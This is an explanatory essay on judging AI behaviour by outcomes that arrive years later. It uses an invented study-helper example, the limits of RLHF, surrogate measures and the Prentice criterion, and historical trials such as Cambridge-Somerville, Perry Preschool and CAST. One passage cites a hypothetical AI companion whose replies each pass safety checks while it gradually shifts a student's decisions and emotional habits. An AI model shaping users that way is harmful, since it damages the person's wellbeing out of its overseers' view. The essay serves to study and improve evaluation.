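# Validating AI behaviour against outcomes that arrive years after the decision

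## Immediate ratings, slow outcomes and the measures that stand in for them

Long-term validation of AI behaviour means checking whether an AI system's behaviour leaves people better or worse off months or years later, in their knowledge, health or way of life. The practice is young and borrows most of its methods. Doctors, education researchers and engineers who run experiments on large websites have long had to choose a drug, a teaching method or a page design before they could see the result that mattered. Over several decades, they have learned when they can rely on an early measurement, partly by making serious mistakes.

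In an invented example, a school has to choose between two versions of an AI study helper for mathematics. Version A gives a full worked solution as soon as a student asks. Version B asks the student to try a step and then offers a hint. Students rate the help out of ten at the end of each session, and A averages 7.5 against 6.5 for B. A year later, the same students sit an exam without AI. Those who used A average 50 marks, and those who used B average 55. Anyone choosing by the ratings alone would pick version A.

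Each version is a *policy*, a rule of behaviour under test. The term comes from machine learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat, whose policy is the rule for turning the heater on or off at each room temperature. Here, a drug or a teaching method also counts as a policy. The score out of ten is an *immediate rating*, a judgement of quality that someone gives during or just after an interaction.

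The *final outcome* is the slow result that matters in itself, in this case the skill that students still have a year later. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary for US medical research, similarly defines a clinical outcome as describing how a person "feels, functions or survives". A *surrogate* is an early measure that an evaluator uses in place of the final outcome, expecting the measure to predict it. Weekly quiz marks or minutes of practice could be surrogates for the exam, and the rating becomes one once the company treats it as evidence of which version teaches better.

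The exam is also an *unaided test*, since students take it without the helper. A student with version A open on the desk may solve more problems tonight than she could alone and still be no better at mathematics. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call the mistake of reading such assisted performance as lasting ability "temporal collapse". They define the usefulness of an AI system as a person's capability after using it minus a reference level, so what the result measures depends on the reference chosen. Comparing her work with the helper tonight with what she could do alone tonight measures assistance. To find out whether she has learned anything, an evaluator has to compare what she can do alone later with what she could do before she used the helper.

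### Reading an experiment

The school wants to know how version A affects students compared with version B. For a single student $i$, this difference is $Y_i(A) - Y_i(B)$, her exam mark after a year with A minus her mark after a year with B. Nobody can observe both marks, because she can spend that year with only one version. An experiment can estimate the average of these differences over many students, called the *treatment effect*.

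The standard way to estimate the effect is *random assignment*, in which the school tosses a coin to decide which version each student gets, so that neither keen nor reluctant students choose their own. Apart from the helper, the two groups then differ only by luck, and the difference between their average marks estimates the effect. Here, B's average is 5 marks higher.

Whether 5 marks is a lot depends on how widely marks vary. The *standard deviation* (SD) is the typical distance of a score from the average, or strictly the square root of the average squared distance. If the exam's SD is 12.5 marks, the gap is 0.4 SD, which can be compared with effects on reading tests or incomes. If marks follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.4 SD would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile. The SD also affects how much the gap is likely to shift by chance. With 25 students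 in each group, chance alone would typically shift it by about 3.5 marks, so a 5-mark difference would be weak evidence. With 400 in each group, the typical shift would be about 0.9 marks.

Without random assignment, the school would have only correlations. Two measures correlate when people who are high on one tend to be high on the other, and the strength is measured from −1 to 1. Neither has to cause the other. People who use a website heavily this week also tend to be using it months later, and *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this to some people having more free time. Studies of chatbots have the same problem when people choose how much to chat. If the heaviest users end up worse off, the chatbot may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to it more. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative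 AI Risks* (2026) warns against inferring cause from such a link when nobody randomised the amount of use.

Developers also use people's judgements to train models, mainly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They start with a language model that can respond to a user's questions and ask people which of its answers they prefer. They fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, each training episode consists of one prompt and one answer, so an exam mark from a year later doesn't affect training unless someone deliberately includes it. Liang, Hu and colleagues' main criticism of RLHF in *RLHS* (2025) is that it relies mostly on immediate assessments of isolated interactions, although the value of advice often depends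 on what happens after the person acts on it.

### Wait, predict or ask again

An evaluator who cares about the exam has three options, and each has a price.

The school can wait for the exam, which requires the fewest assumptions. Sigerson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 26 experts in online experiments, conclude that there is "no substitute" for a well-run long experiment. But waiting can take years. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie estimates that a typical evaluation of a development programme takes five years or more, counting a year or two for setup and first measurements, the programme itself, and another year or two before the follow-up. An AI developer on that timetable would probably be learning about a model it had replaced long ago, and in the meantime half the students would have had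 the worse helper.

People also drop out of long studies. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss, known as *attrition*, among the practical difficulties of controlled studies that follow AI users. Attrition can bias the result as well as shrink the sample. If the students who drop out of group A are mainly those who were struggling, the ones who remain make A look better than it is, and the coin toss no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

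Predicting the exam from surrogates is much faster. Online experiments usually last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, while the platforms that run them care about results over quarters or years. Their standard problem is to take seven days of clicks, likes and return visits and forecast how a change in ranking will alter the number of daily users six months on. They add that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change is a tweak to the model or its standing instructions. (The long-term outcome in their paper is a business one. By that standard, a student who can no longer work without the helper might well count as a success.)

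In medicine, using an early measure can shorten a trial by years. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of treatment after surgery for one type of early breast cancer. About 6 years pass before a fifth of patients have relapsed or died, and about 13 before a fifth have died, so a trial that can safely count relapses might report in half the time. But the evaluator is then less certain of the result, because it depends on the link between the early measure and the late one. The evaluator has to establish that link from older data that include both measures, and it has to hold for the new policy as well.

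The evaluator can also ask people again once they have seen some of the consequences, to get a *hindsight rating*. This is easy to do and catches disappointments that nobody could have noticed at the time. But people looking back know only how things went, and to judge a policy they would also need to know how things would have gone without it. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared participants' assessments of a US job-training programme with effects estimated from a randomised experiment on the same programme, and found the two unrelated. The participants' answers did track things they could see, such as how much service they had received and how their situation had changed since before the programme. Similarly, a student who passes the exam after a year with version A will probably give A the credit, even if she would have done better with B.

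Asking raters later still means waiting for the outcome. Liang and colleagues propose shortening the wait by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge, partly because exposing people to real consequences is practically and ethically difficult. The evaluator then depends on the simulation being roughly right.

### How a good predictor can pick the wrong policy

Predicting the final outcome from a surrogate can fail completely even when the two correlate strongly, which is when prediction looks safest, as the four invented students below show. Each row gives two versions of the same year for one student, though a real student could live through only one.

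| Student | Rating of A | Exam after A | Rating of B | Exam after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Ben | 7 | 45 | 6 | 50 |
| Chloe | 8 | 55 | 7 | 60 |
| Dev | 9 | 65 | 8 | 70 |
| Average | 7.5 | 50 | 6.5 | 55 |

Among students using the same version, ratings and marks have a correlation of 1. Across all eight pairs of ratings and marks, the correlation is still 0.80, which would satisfy most researchers. Yet every student rates version A one point higher than version B and scores five marks lower after using A.

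Suppose the company has old data only on version B. There, each extra rating point goes with 10 more marks, so the company forecasts that A, with its extra point, will raise the average by 10. The true effect is −5. The forecast leaves out the difference between an A user and a B user who give the same rating: Ben gives A a 7 and gets 45, while Chloe gives B a 7 and gets 60. Putting that 15-mark gap back in gives the right answer:

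effect on exam = (10 marks per point × 1 point) − 15 marks = −5 marks

If the gap were zero, the forecast would have been correct. This condition is called the *Prentice criterion*. It means that once you know the surrogate, you learn nothing more about the final outcome from knowing the policy.

Baker and Kramer make the same argument with a graph in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003). They draw a straight line for each treatment group, linking the surrogate to the final outcome. When the lines differ, an evaluator who relies on the surrogate can get the direction of the treatment effect wrong, even if the surrogate and outcome are perfectly correlated within each group. An evaluator who could predict both lines from earlier studies would still reach the right answer, but Baker and Kramer think this is rarely possible because each new treatment is likely to have its own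 line.

Buyse and colleagues describe several ways the link between a surrogate and the final outcome can fail for cancer drugs, and these also apply to the study helper. Some other trait may drive both measures. For example, diligent students may enjoy any helper and pass any exam, so raising the rating would not raise the mark. The policy may also affect the final outcome other than through the surrogate, as when version A pleases students but takes away their practice. Or people may react to the surrogate. A teacher who sees poor quiz marks in group B may give those students extra lessons, so the quiz gap may no longer predict exam results.

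McKenzie's World Bank article gives a less obvious, hypothetical case, based on his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Some women always work, some never do, and some work only while the subsidy lasts. In past records, women with jobs at 23 and 24 mostly have jobs at 30, so early employment looks like an excellent surrogate for later employment. When the subsidy raises early employment, the evaluator therefore forecasts a lasting gain. But the pattern in the records comes from the first two groups, while the whole rise comes from the third, whose early jobs don't predict later ones because these women stop working when the subsidy ends. McKenzie considers the forecast more believable when it uses several kinds of early measure, including some taken after the subsidy has ended.

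### What AI evaluators measure at present

Most tests of AI systems stop at a single reply or a single sitting, so they do not reach the point where these problems arise. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reports that a static, single-turn format "dominates existing benchmarks", and that even tests aimed at human outcomes often score isolated responses. Its own test uses six-turn conversations between the model and a simulated user, which another language model judges. This is an improvement on testing one reply, but the conversations are still short, and because the user is simulated, there are no later outcomes to check.

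*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) maps 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for language models. Among those from January to August 2026, about 95% used a fixed set of items, tasks or starting states. About 28% involved interaction, up from under 10% in the same months of 2024, but this category covers any task in which the model's actions bring feedback, including work on software with no human present. People directly judged the results in 4.7% of the papers, about half the share of two years earlier, while language models did at least some of the scoring in 40%. Wang did not record whether each test followed its users afterwards.

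Tests of emotional and social support have the same limit, although they concern people's welfare. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for social uses of chatbots, scores replies to an opening message or in conversations of at most five turns. The earlier replies in the longer conversations come from ChatGPT, so the scores cannot show how the tested model's own behaviour changes a conversation, let alone a user's attachment to the model. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes work on AI emotional support as largely confined to single sessions, and cites a review of 32 randomised trials, most of which reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks.

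Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, describe a case that such tests could miss. A student talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the standard safety checks, but over those months the student's decisions and emotional habits shift in a worrying direction. Mitchell and colleagues are among those now calling for long-term measurement, but researchers disagree on what counts as long-term. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives a one-week study as its example, and the reason it gives for running even that long is that people tend to rate a tool higher while it is new.

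## From 1939: two childhood programmes whose follow-ups reversed the first verdict

Some studies of childhood programmes have followed people for most of their lives, which no study of AI users has had time to do. In two well-known cases, the later results contradicted the earlier ones, making one programme look worse and the other look better.

### Five years with a counsellor

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935 to find out whether steady friendship with an adult could keep boys out of crime. According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), a committee looked for boys aged 5 to 13 in working-class districts of two Massachusetts cities. The committee chose both "difficult" and "average" boys so that taking part would not mark a boy as a future criminal.

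Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 traits, including health, aggressiveness and the father's occupation, and matched them into 325 pairs as alike as possible. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. The exceptions were 40 boys who joined the group a brother was already in and eight who entered after the programme had begun. Social researchers of the time mostly trusted matching more than chance. A 1923 education textbook, which Welsh, Podolsky and Zane (2020) quote in *Between medicine and criminology*, called chance selection "merely an economical substitute for measurement". Cabot used both matching and chance, so that chance would even out whatever the ratings had missed.

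The counsellors started work in June 1939 and visited each family about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored more than half of the boys, arranged medical or psychiatric help for over 100 and sent a quarter to summer camp. The comparison boys got no special services. Because of wartime shortages, the staff had to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and end the programme in 1945, although Cabot had planned for it to run ten years.

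The first evaluation, in 1948, used court records for all 325 original pairs. Courts had seen 96 of the treated boys, charged with 264 offences, and 92 of the comparison boys, charged with 216. Neither difference was statistically significant. In 1956 the researchers checked the remaining 253 pairs and again found no effect from the five years of help. By then 107 treated men and 95 comparison men had a conviction for a serious crime, but the treated men had slightly fewer convictions in total, 315 against 344.

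### What the men said and what the records showed

In 1975 the criminologist Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 evaluation, began looking again for the men, who were by then in their forties. About two thirds of the treated men felt the programme had helped them, according to a summary by the NZ Skeptics society.

But McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, found that the treated men had done worse than the men who got no help. Among men with at least one conviction, 78% of the treated group had committed a second crime, against 67% of the comparison group. In this paper and a second one in 1981, she also found that treated men were more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness, and high blood pressure or heart trouble. More of them had died before 35. Those who worked had less prestigious jobs and liked them less.

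The men may have been sincere. Like the participants in the US job-training programme, they could remember the help but could not compare their lives with what would have happened without it.

McCord looked for an explanation for many years. She found some support for the idea that the counsellors had raised expectations that adult life then disappointed. She also considered that the boys had come to depend on their counsellors, or that the programme had labelled them as troublemakers after all. In the 1990s she came to suspect the summer camps, which probably gave the boys a lot of unstructured time to encourage one another's bad behaviour. Much of the harm appeared among the boys who had gone to camp, but the counsellors had chosen who went. If they picked the boys who worried them most, those boys might have turned out badly anyway. The coin toss can't rule this out because it did not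 decide who went to camp.

### How far to believe the harm

Parts of McCord's finding are weaker than its reputation as a standard warning about good intentions suggests. The crime figure covers only men who already had one conviction. The programme could have changed who got a first conviction, so the two groups of offenders may differ by more than chance.

The groups also started out slightly unequal. Welsh and colleagues cite the criminologist Denise Gottfredson's observation that the comparison boys had the better average on 19 of 20 background measures, though each difference was small. For instance, 38% of the treated boys had no father at home, against 32% of the others. The cut of 1942 may have added to the problem, because staff chose which pairs to drop partly by how well the treated boy cooperated with his counsellor. Dropping his partner too kept the numbers equal, but nobody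 knew whether the partner would have cooperated, so the staff were selecting on something they could observe in only one group.

Then there is the number of outcomes. Researchers usually accept a result as significant if chance would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. If a programme has no effect at all and an evaluator runs $n$ separate tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

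$$1 - 0.95^n$$

McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so a few bad results could have been luck. If a programme has no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 23% for 5 independent tests, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50 (Institute of Education Sciences, 2025). McCord found several differences, and all went against the treated group, which is harder to attribute to luck. But heavy drinking, crime, illness and early death tend to occur in the same people, so together these results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings would be.

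Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, checked death records 72 years after the programme ended. In the 235 pairs where they could trace both men, 220 treated men and 210 comparison men had died, a ratio of 1.05. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 0.99 to 1.11. Nearly everyone had died by then, so the timing of the deaths is more informative than the totals. They estimated that the treated men's death rate at any given age was 18% higher, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher.

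They concluded that the harm to survival seen in middle age had not persisted. This is a fair reading, although the data would also fit a moderate lasting harm. The study also did not repeat McCord's test, because she had counted deaths before 35 and the new analysis used cut-offs from 40 to 65. The evidence that the programme failed to prevent crime is strong and the evidence that it did damage is suggestive, though neither conclusion fits the men's own assessment.

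### A gain in IQ that did not last

An early measure misled in the other direction at the Perry Elementary School in Ypsilanti, Michigan. In the early 1960s, researchers there enrolled 123 disadvantaged African-American children who were meant to have IQs between 70 and 85, compared with a population average of 100. *Analyzing social experiments as implemented* (Heckman, Moon and colleagues, 2010) reports that the treated children attended preschool from the age of three for two and a half hours each weekday during the school year, and that a teacher visited them at home every week. The programme lasted two years, or one year for the first group to enter. Researchers then surveyed the treated and untreated children annually until age 15, and again at 19, 27 and 40.

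*Lifetime Effects* (Schweinhart, Montie and colleagues, 2005) reports that at age five, 67% of the preschool group had an IQ of 90 or more, against 28% of the comparison group. By about age ten, the two groups had almost the same average IQ, so anyone who judged the preschool by IQ at that point would have considered it an expensive failure.

The adult results were much better. In the preschool group, 65% had finished high school, against 45% of the comparison group. At 40, the preschool group's median earnings were $20,800 a year, against $15,300 for the comparison group. Police had arrested 36% of the preschool group five or more times, against 55% of the comparison group. If these differences are real, the preschool must have helped mainly through something other than a lasting rise in IQ.

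Many researchers doubted that the reported effects were real. Each group had only about 25 children of each sex, so a few unusual lives could change an average substantially. The economist Eric Hanushek and the lawyer Alfred Lindseth considered the sample too small to support any valid conclusion. Others suspected that earlier reports had picked out the significant results from a much longer list.

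The assignment was also only partly random. The staff ranked the children by IQ and split the odd and even ranks into two groups. They swapped some children to balance sex and family background, then tossed a coin to decide which group would get the preschool. Younger siblings of children in the study joined the same group as their sibling. After the toss, the staff moved five children of working mothers out of the preschool group because their mothers could not easily manage home visits and half-day classes. Children of working mothers had scored higher on tests at the start, so moving these five probably gave the comparison group an advantage and made the preschool look less effective.

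Heckman and colleagues reanalysed the data using a *permutation test*, because standard significance tests can go wrong in small samples. Suppose three of six children attend the preschool, and those three later earn the most. There are 20 ways to choose three children out of six. If the preschool made no difference, each group of three was equally likely to be the top earners, so this result would happen by chance 1 time in 20. With 123 children, a computer shuffles the labels "preschool" and "no preschool" thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. To allow for the staff's swaps, the team shuffled labels only among children with similar backgrounds and adjusted for remaining differences, such as whether the mother worked.

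They also tested all 715 outcomes. If the preschool had had no effect, about 5% should have been significant at the 5% level by chance, but 23% were. This is only a rough guide, because one fact about a person's life, such as a long prison sentence, can show up in dozens of outcomes. For their main conclusions they used a stricter method. They took a group of related outcomes and calculated how strong the best result would be by chance alone. If the actual best result was stronger, they set it aside and tested the next one the same way.

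After correcting for the flawed assignment, substantial effects remained for both sexes. They were stronger for women in early adulthood and for men later on. The correction also made the evidence stronger than in earlier analyses. However, nobody recorded exactly how the staff chose which working mothers' children to move. If the staff also considered how well each child was doing, the adjustment would not fully correct for that. The results also come from very disadvantaged children at a time when few of them had any other preschool to attend, so they are weak evidence about the effects of free preschool for everyone today.

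### Running a study for decades

An evaluator who relied on the men's praise would have kept a counselling programme that did not work and may have done harm, while relying on IQ scores at age ten would have meant closing a preschool that probably helped. To catch these mistakes, researchers had to find the same people decades later and compare them fairly. In follow-ups of school programmes between 2009 and 2024, gains faded, returned or reversed, so the loss of an early gain does not mean that a benefit will appear later.

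Finding the participants took a lot of work. McCord kept careful track of names, aliases, birth dates and old addresses, and by 1979 she had located records for 494 of the 506 men. It helped that 78% still lived in Massachusetts. She offered $20 for an interview. Northeastern University researchers who went through her letters found that she had asked her staff to call her "Dr. McCord" when writing to the men, because she feared that some would drop out if they realised she was a woman. For the mortality study, her successors searched state and national death records, genealogy websites and obituaries, and traced all but 18 of the men. The Perry researchers interviewed 91% of their participants at age 40, and most of the others had died.

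Even a little attrition can distort a comparison if it is uneven. In the mortality study, 5 of the missing men came from the treated group and 13 from the comparison group. The researchers had confirmed 231 deaths among the 253 treated men and 215 among the 253 others, a gap of 6.3 percentage points. But some of the missing men had surely died too. If all 13 missing comparison men were dead and all 5 missing treated men were alive, the gap would be only 1.2 points. In the opposite case, it would be 8.3 points. An evaluator can always calculate these two extremes, and if they lead to different decisions, the study has lost too many people to settle the question. Welsh and colleagues instead dropped both members of any pair with a missing man. This keeps the remaining pairs intact but discards data, and it can still mislead if the missing men differ from those who remain.

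People also quit the programme without leaving the study, and the evaluator has to count them in the group they were first assigned to. Suppose this time that neither version of the study helper has any effect. In each group, half the students are diligent and score 60, and the other half score 40, so both groups average 50. If every less diligent student gives up on version B because it won't hand over answers, the students still using it average 60. Comparing them with everyone in group A would show a 10-mark benefit that does not exist. Comparing all the students first given B with all those first given A correctly shows no benefit. However, this measures the effect of being offered a helper, which will be smaller than the effect of using it if many people never do. At Perry, the same rule would count the five children of working mothers with the preschool group, although they never attended.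 Heckman and colleagues instead analysed the groups as they ended up and adjusted for the change.

Official records make it easier to include everyone, because a conviction or a death is recorded even if the person never answers a researcher's letter. McCord's team had records for 98% of the men but interviews or questionnaires from only 68%, so her findings on job satisfaction are more exposed to attrition than those on crime. Records also don't depend on memory or on gratitude to a counsellor. But they miss undetected crimes and don't show whether a person is satisfied with work. A long study usually needs both records and interviews or questionnaires, and the evaluator should know how many people each result is based on.

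The last safeguard takes almost no effort, but it must be done before anyone sees the data. The evaluators write down which outcomes they will base the verdict on, when they will measure them and how they will test them. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, this would have meant choosing in advance whether an early death was one before 35 or before 40. A short list of outcomes also helps, because correcting for more tests makes a real effect harder to detect. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so an evaluator with 3 outcomes must test each at about 1.7%, and one with 50 must test each at 0.1%. With 123 children, very few true effects would be large enough to pass at 0.1%.

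## From 1989: a heart-drug trial and the rules for a valid surrogate

The counselling and preschool studies took decades to overturn an early verdict, but a trial of heart drugs had done so by 1989, less than two years after it began, because the final outcome was death and the patients had recently had heart attacks. That year, the statistician Ross Prentice published a formal definition of a valid surrogate, which statisticians have refined and disputed since.

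### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack destroys part of the heart muscle, and many survivors then have extra beats, often unnoticed, that start too early in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythm electrically in the late 1960s, and doctors treated the extra beats as possible early signs of a fatal rhythm. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, they did this for two decades without evidence that it helped.

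DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* cites studies that linked having more of these beats to a fourfold higher death rate. Two newer drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats better than older drugs did, and patients tolerated them better. Trials of earlier drugs had not shown fewer deaths, but doctors widely believed that suppression must save lives. Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) reports manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989.

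The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test the belief. A pilot study of about 500 patients had already confirmed that encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed the beats, and had found no major toxicity. CAST was to enrol 4,400 patients and count deaths.

Before the comparison started, every patient tried one or more of the drugs, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could take part in it. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this run-in and 1,727 (75%) had passed, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers then randomly gave each of these patients either the drug that had worked for them or an identical-looking placebo. Because a drug had suppressed the extra beats in everyone in both groups, a failure to suppress them could not explain the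 result if the treated group fared no better.

### The deaths

The designers planned to test only whether the drugs prevented deaths. They doubted that a monitoring board would let any trial run long enough to prove harm. The independent board that monitored the results still added a threshold for harm, although its members did not expect to need it.

The board first saw results in September 1988. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients and the other had 19 among 571. The tables labelled the groups X and Y, and the board chose not to ask which was which, since 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected over the whole trial. There was a case for waiting, because clinics had not yet reported every death. The complete figures for that date would have been 10 and 22, which is still worrying but would not have crossed the threshold.

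By the spring the gap had widened. The board learned that the group with more deaths was taking the drugs. It had staff check the treatment codes and asked the clinics for any deaths they had not yet reported. In April 1989 the results for all three drugs combined crossed the threshold for harm. Almost all the deaths were among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or the matching placebos, so the board recommended stopping those two drugs. By then the trial had recorded only about 15% of the deaths its investigators had planned for.

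| Report and outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 1989: deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| 1989: deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| 1991: deaths and cardiac arrests from any cause | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

Over an average of ten months, patients on the drugs died 2.5 times as often as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The 1991 figures include late reports. Summaries such as the one in NEJM Journal Watch give 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo, but the breakdown that DeMets and Friedman reprint includes eight people whom doctors revived, seven on the drugs and one on placebo. Leaving them out gives 56 deaths against 25, which doesn't change the conclusion.

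DeMets and Friedman write that if the board stopped the trial too early, doctors might not believe the result and would go on prescribing the drugs. But if it waited for more certainty, more patients in the trial would die.

An ordinary doctor could hardly have discovered the problem. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 95% on placebo and 90% on the drugs. A doctor who gave the drugs to 20 such patients would typically have lost two in a year instead of one. The extra death would probably not have raised suspicion about the drugs, because the patients were already known to be at risk of sudden death and their heart recordings had improved.

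The run-in also kept the researchers from measuring the drugs' early harm. Everyone in it took a drug, so there was no comparison group for deaths in those weeks, and anyone who died or reacted badly never entered the main trial. When CAST continued with moricizine alone, the researchers randomised the two-week run-in as well. The board ended the trial in July 1991, when 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly in those two weeks. The final count was 17 to 3. A trial of an AI study helper would also miss early harm if it enrolled only students who had already used the helper happily for a month.

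### Prentice's definition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, thought that researchers used the word "surrogate" too loosely. Some accepted a measure if it correlated well with the final outcome. He wanted a test for any difference between treatments on the surrogate to also be a valid test for a difference in the final outcome. Treatments should differ on the surrogate when they differ on the final outcome, and only then.

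In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) write his requirements as four conditions. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the final outcome. $P(T \mid Z)$ is the probability of each final outcome for people given treatment $Z$.

| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| $P(S \mid Z) \neq P(S)$ | The treatment changes the surrogate. |
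| $P(T \mid Z) \neq P(T)$ | The treatment changes the final outcome. |
| $P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$ | The surrogate predicts the final outcome. |
| $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$ | Once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells nothing more about the final outcome. |

The last row is the Prentice criterion. For CAST, it would mean that a patient with two extra beats an hour has the same risk of death whether or not a drug is keeping the number down. Prentice's own version applies to death rates over time. It requires that patients with the same surrogate history so far have the same death rate at any moment under each treatment.

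To see why the criterion matters, take a final outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as death within a year. The risk in a treatment group is the average of the risks at each level of the surrogate, weighted by the share of patients at that level:

$$P(T=1 \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T=1 \mid S=s, Z)\, P(S=s \mid Z)$$

If the criterion holds, the risk of death at a given level of the surrogate doesn't depend on the treatment, so $Z$ drops out of the first factor. If the treatment also leaves the surrogate unchanged, $Z$ drops out of the second factor. Nothing on the right then depends on the treatment, so a treatment that doesn't affect the surrogate doesn't affect the risk of death either.

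The reverse does not always hold. Buyse and Molenberghs give invented data in which the risk of a bad outcome, with or without treatment, is 20% for patients at the first surrogate level, 50% at the second and 80% at the third. Without treatment, the numbers of patients at these levels are 50, 300 and 150. With treatment, they are 150, 100 and 250. The criterion holds and the treatment changes the surrogate, but it moves patients from the middle level to both of the others, and each group has 280 bad outcomes. Buyse and Molenberghs show that this can't happen when the surrogate has only two possible values.

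Prentice also held that a surrogate's validity depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure readings may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood pressure drugs, but they are unlikely to be one for cholesterol drugs, which act in a different way. Similarly, a quiz that correctly ranks two textbooks might still be a poor measure of an AI helper.

### Why the conditions are hard to check

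An evaluator needs data on both the surrogate and the final outcome to test the criterion, but anyone who has those data for a treatment already knows how it affects the final outcome. Evaluators therefore hope that a surrogate checked on one treatment will also work for similar ones. Prentice thought this reasonable for different schedules of breast cancer screening, for example, but described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general.

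Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by how many women develop advanced cancer, without waiting for deaths. For that count to meet the criterion for a valid surrogate, the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death. It must also be narrow enough that a woman with advanced cancer has the same risk of death whether or not she attended screening. Broadening the definition to satisfy the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, because screening may find some of the included cancers earlier, when they are easier to treat.

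The criterion requires a difference to be exactly zero, which is hard to prove even with good data. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) point out in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* that a significant difference counts against the surrogate, but a non-significant one may mean only that the study was small.

Comparing patients with the same surrogate value can also mislead, because random assignment makes the two whole groups alike, but not the patients within them who share a surrogate value. A patient whose tumour shrank on a weak drug may have been healthier to begin with than one who needed a strong drug to get the same result. Similarly, the invented students Chloe and Ben each gave their study helper a 7, but Chloe, who used version B, was a stronger student than Ben, who used version A. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple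 surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the usual model leaves out such common causes of the surrogate and the final outcome, so a surrogate can pass the test even if the treatment doesn't work through it.

Some statisticians reject the criterion altogether. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* discusses a calculation, based on the criterion, that a breast cancer trial would yield nearly three times as much information about deaths by predicting them from early measures as by observing them. The authors accept the mathematics but call the criterion "the fundamental problem". It produces this odd result because it assumes that the treatment affects death only through the early measures. All other influences on who dies are then treated as noise, which a prediction leaves out. If the drug has an unsuspected lethal side effect, the prediction also leaves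 out the deaths that would reveal it.

### Freedman's proportion

Since nobody can prove that a surrogate captures the whole effect, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much it captures. Let $\beta$ be the treatment's effect on the final outcome, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains when comparing people with the same surrogate value. The *proportion of treatment effect explained* is

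$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If nothing remains, the proportion is 1. They suggested accepting a surrogate only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above a chosen level, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

They tried this on a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either a cholesterol-lowering drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. After the first year, 6.9% of the drug group had a heart attack or died of heart disease, against 8.8% of the placebo group. The drug lowered the logarithm of the odds of these events by 0.26. Among men with similar cholesterol one year in, the reduction was 0.13, so cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. The 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%.

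The interval is so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance. In conditions like those of the cholesterol trial, a study with an effect of two standard errors would have only a 39% chance of showing that a surrogate explains more than half of the effect, even if the surrogate explains all of it. With four standard errors, that chance rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than three quarters is still only 25%. Buyse and Molenberghs remark that if researchers could measure the effect on the final outcome that precisely, they would not need a surrogate.

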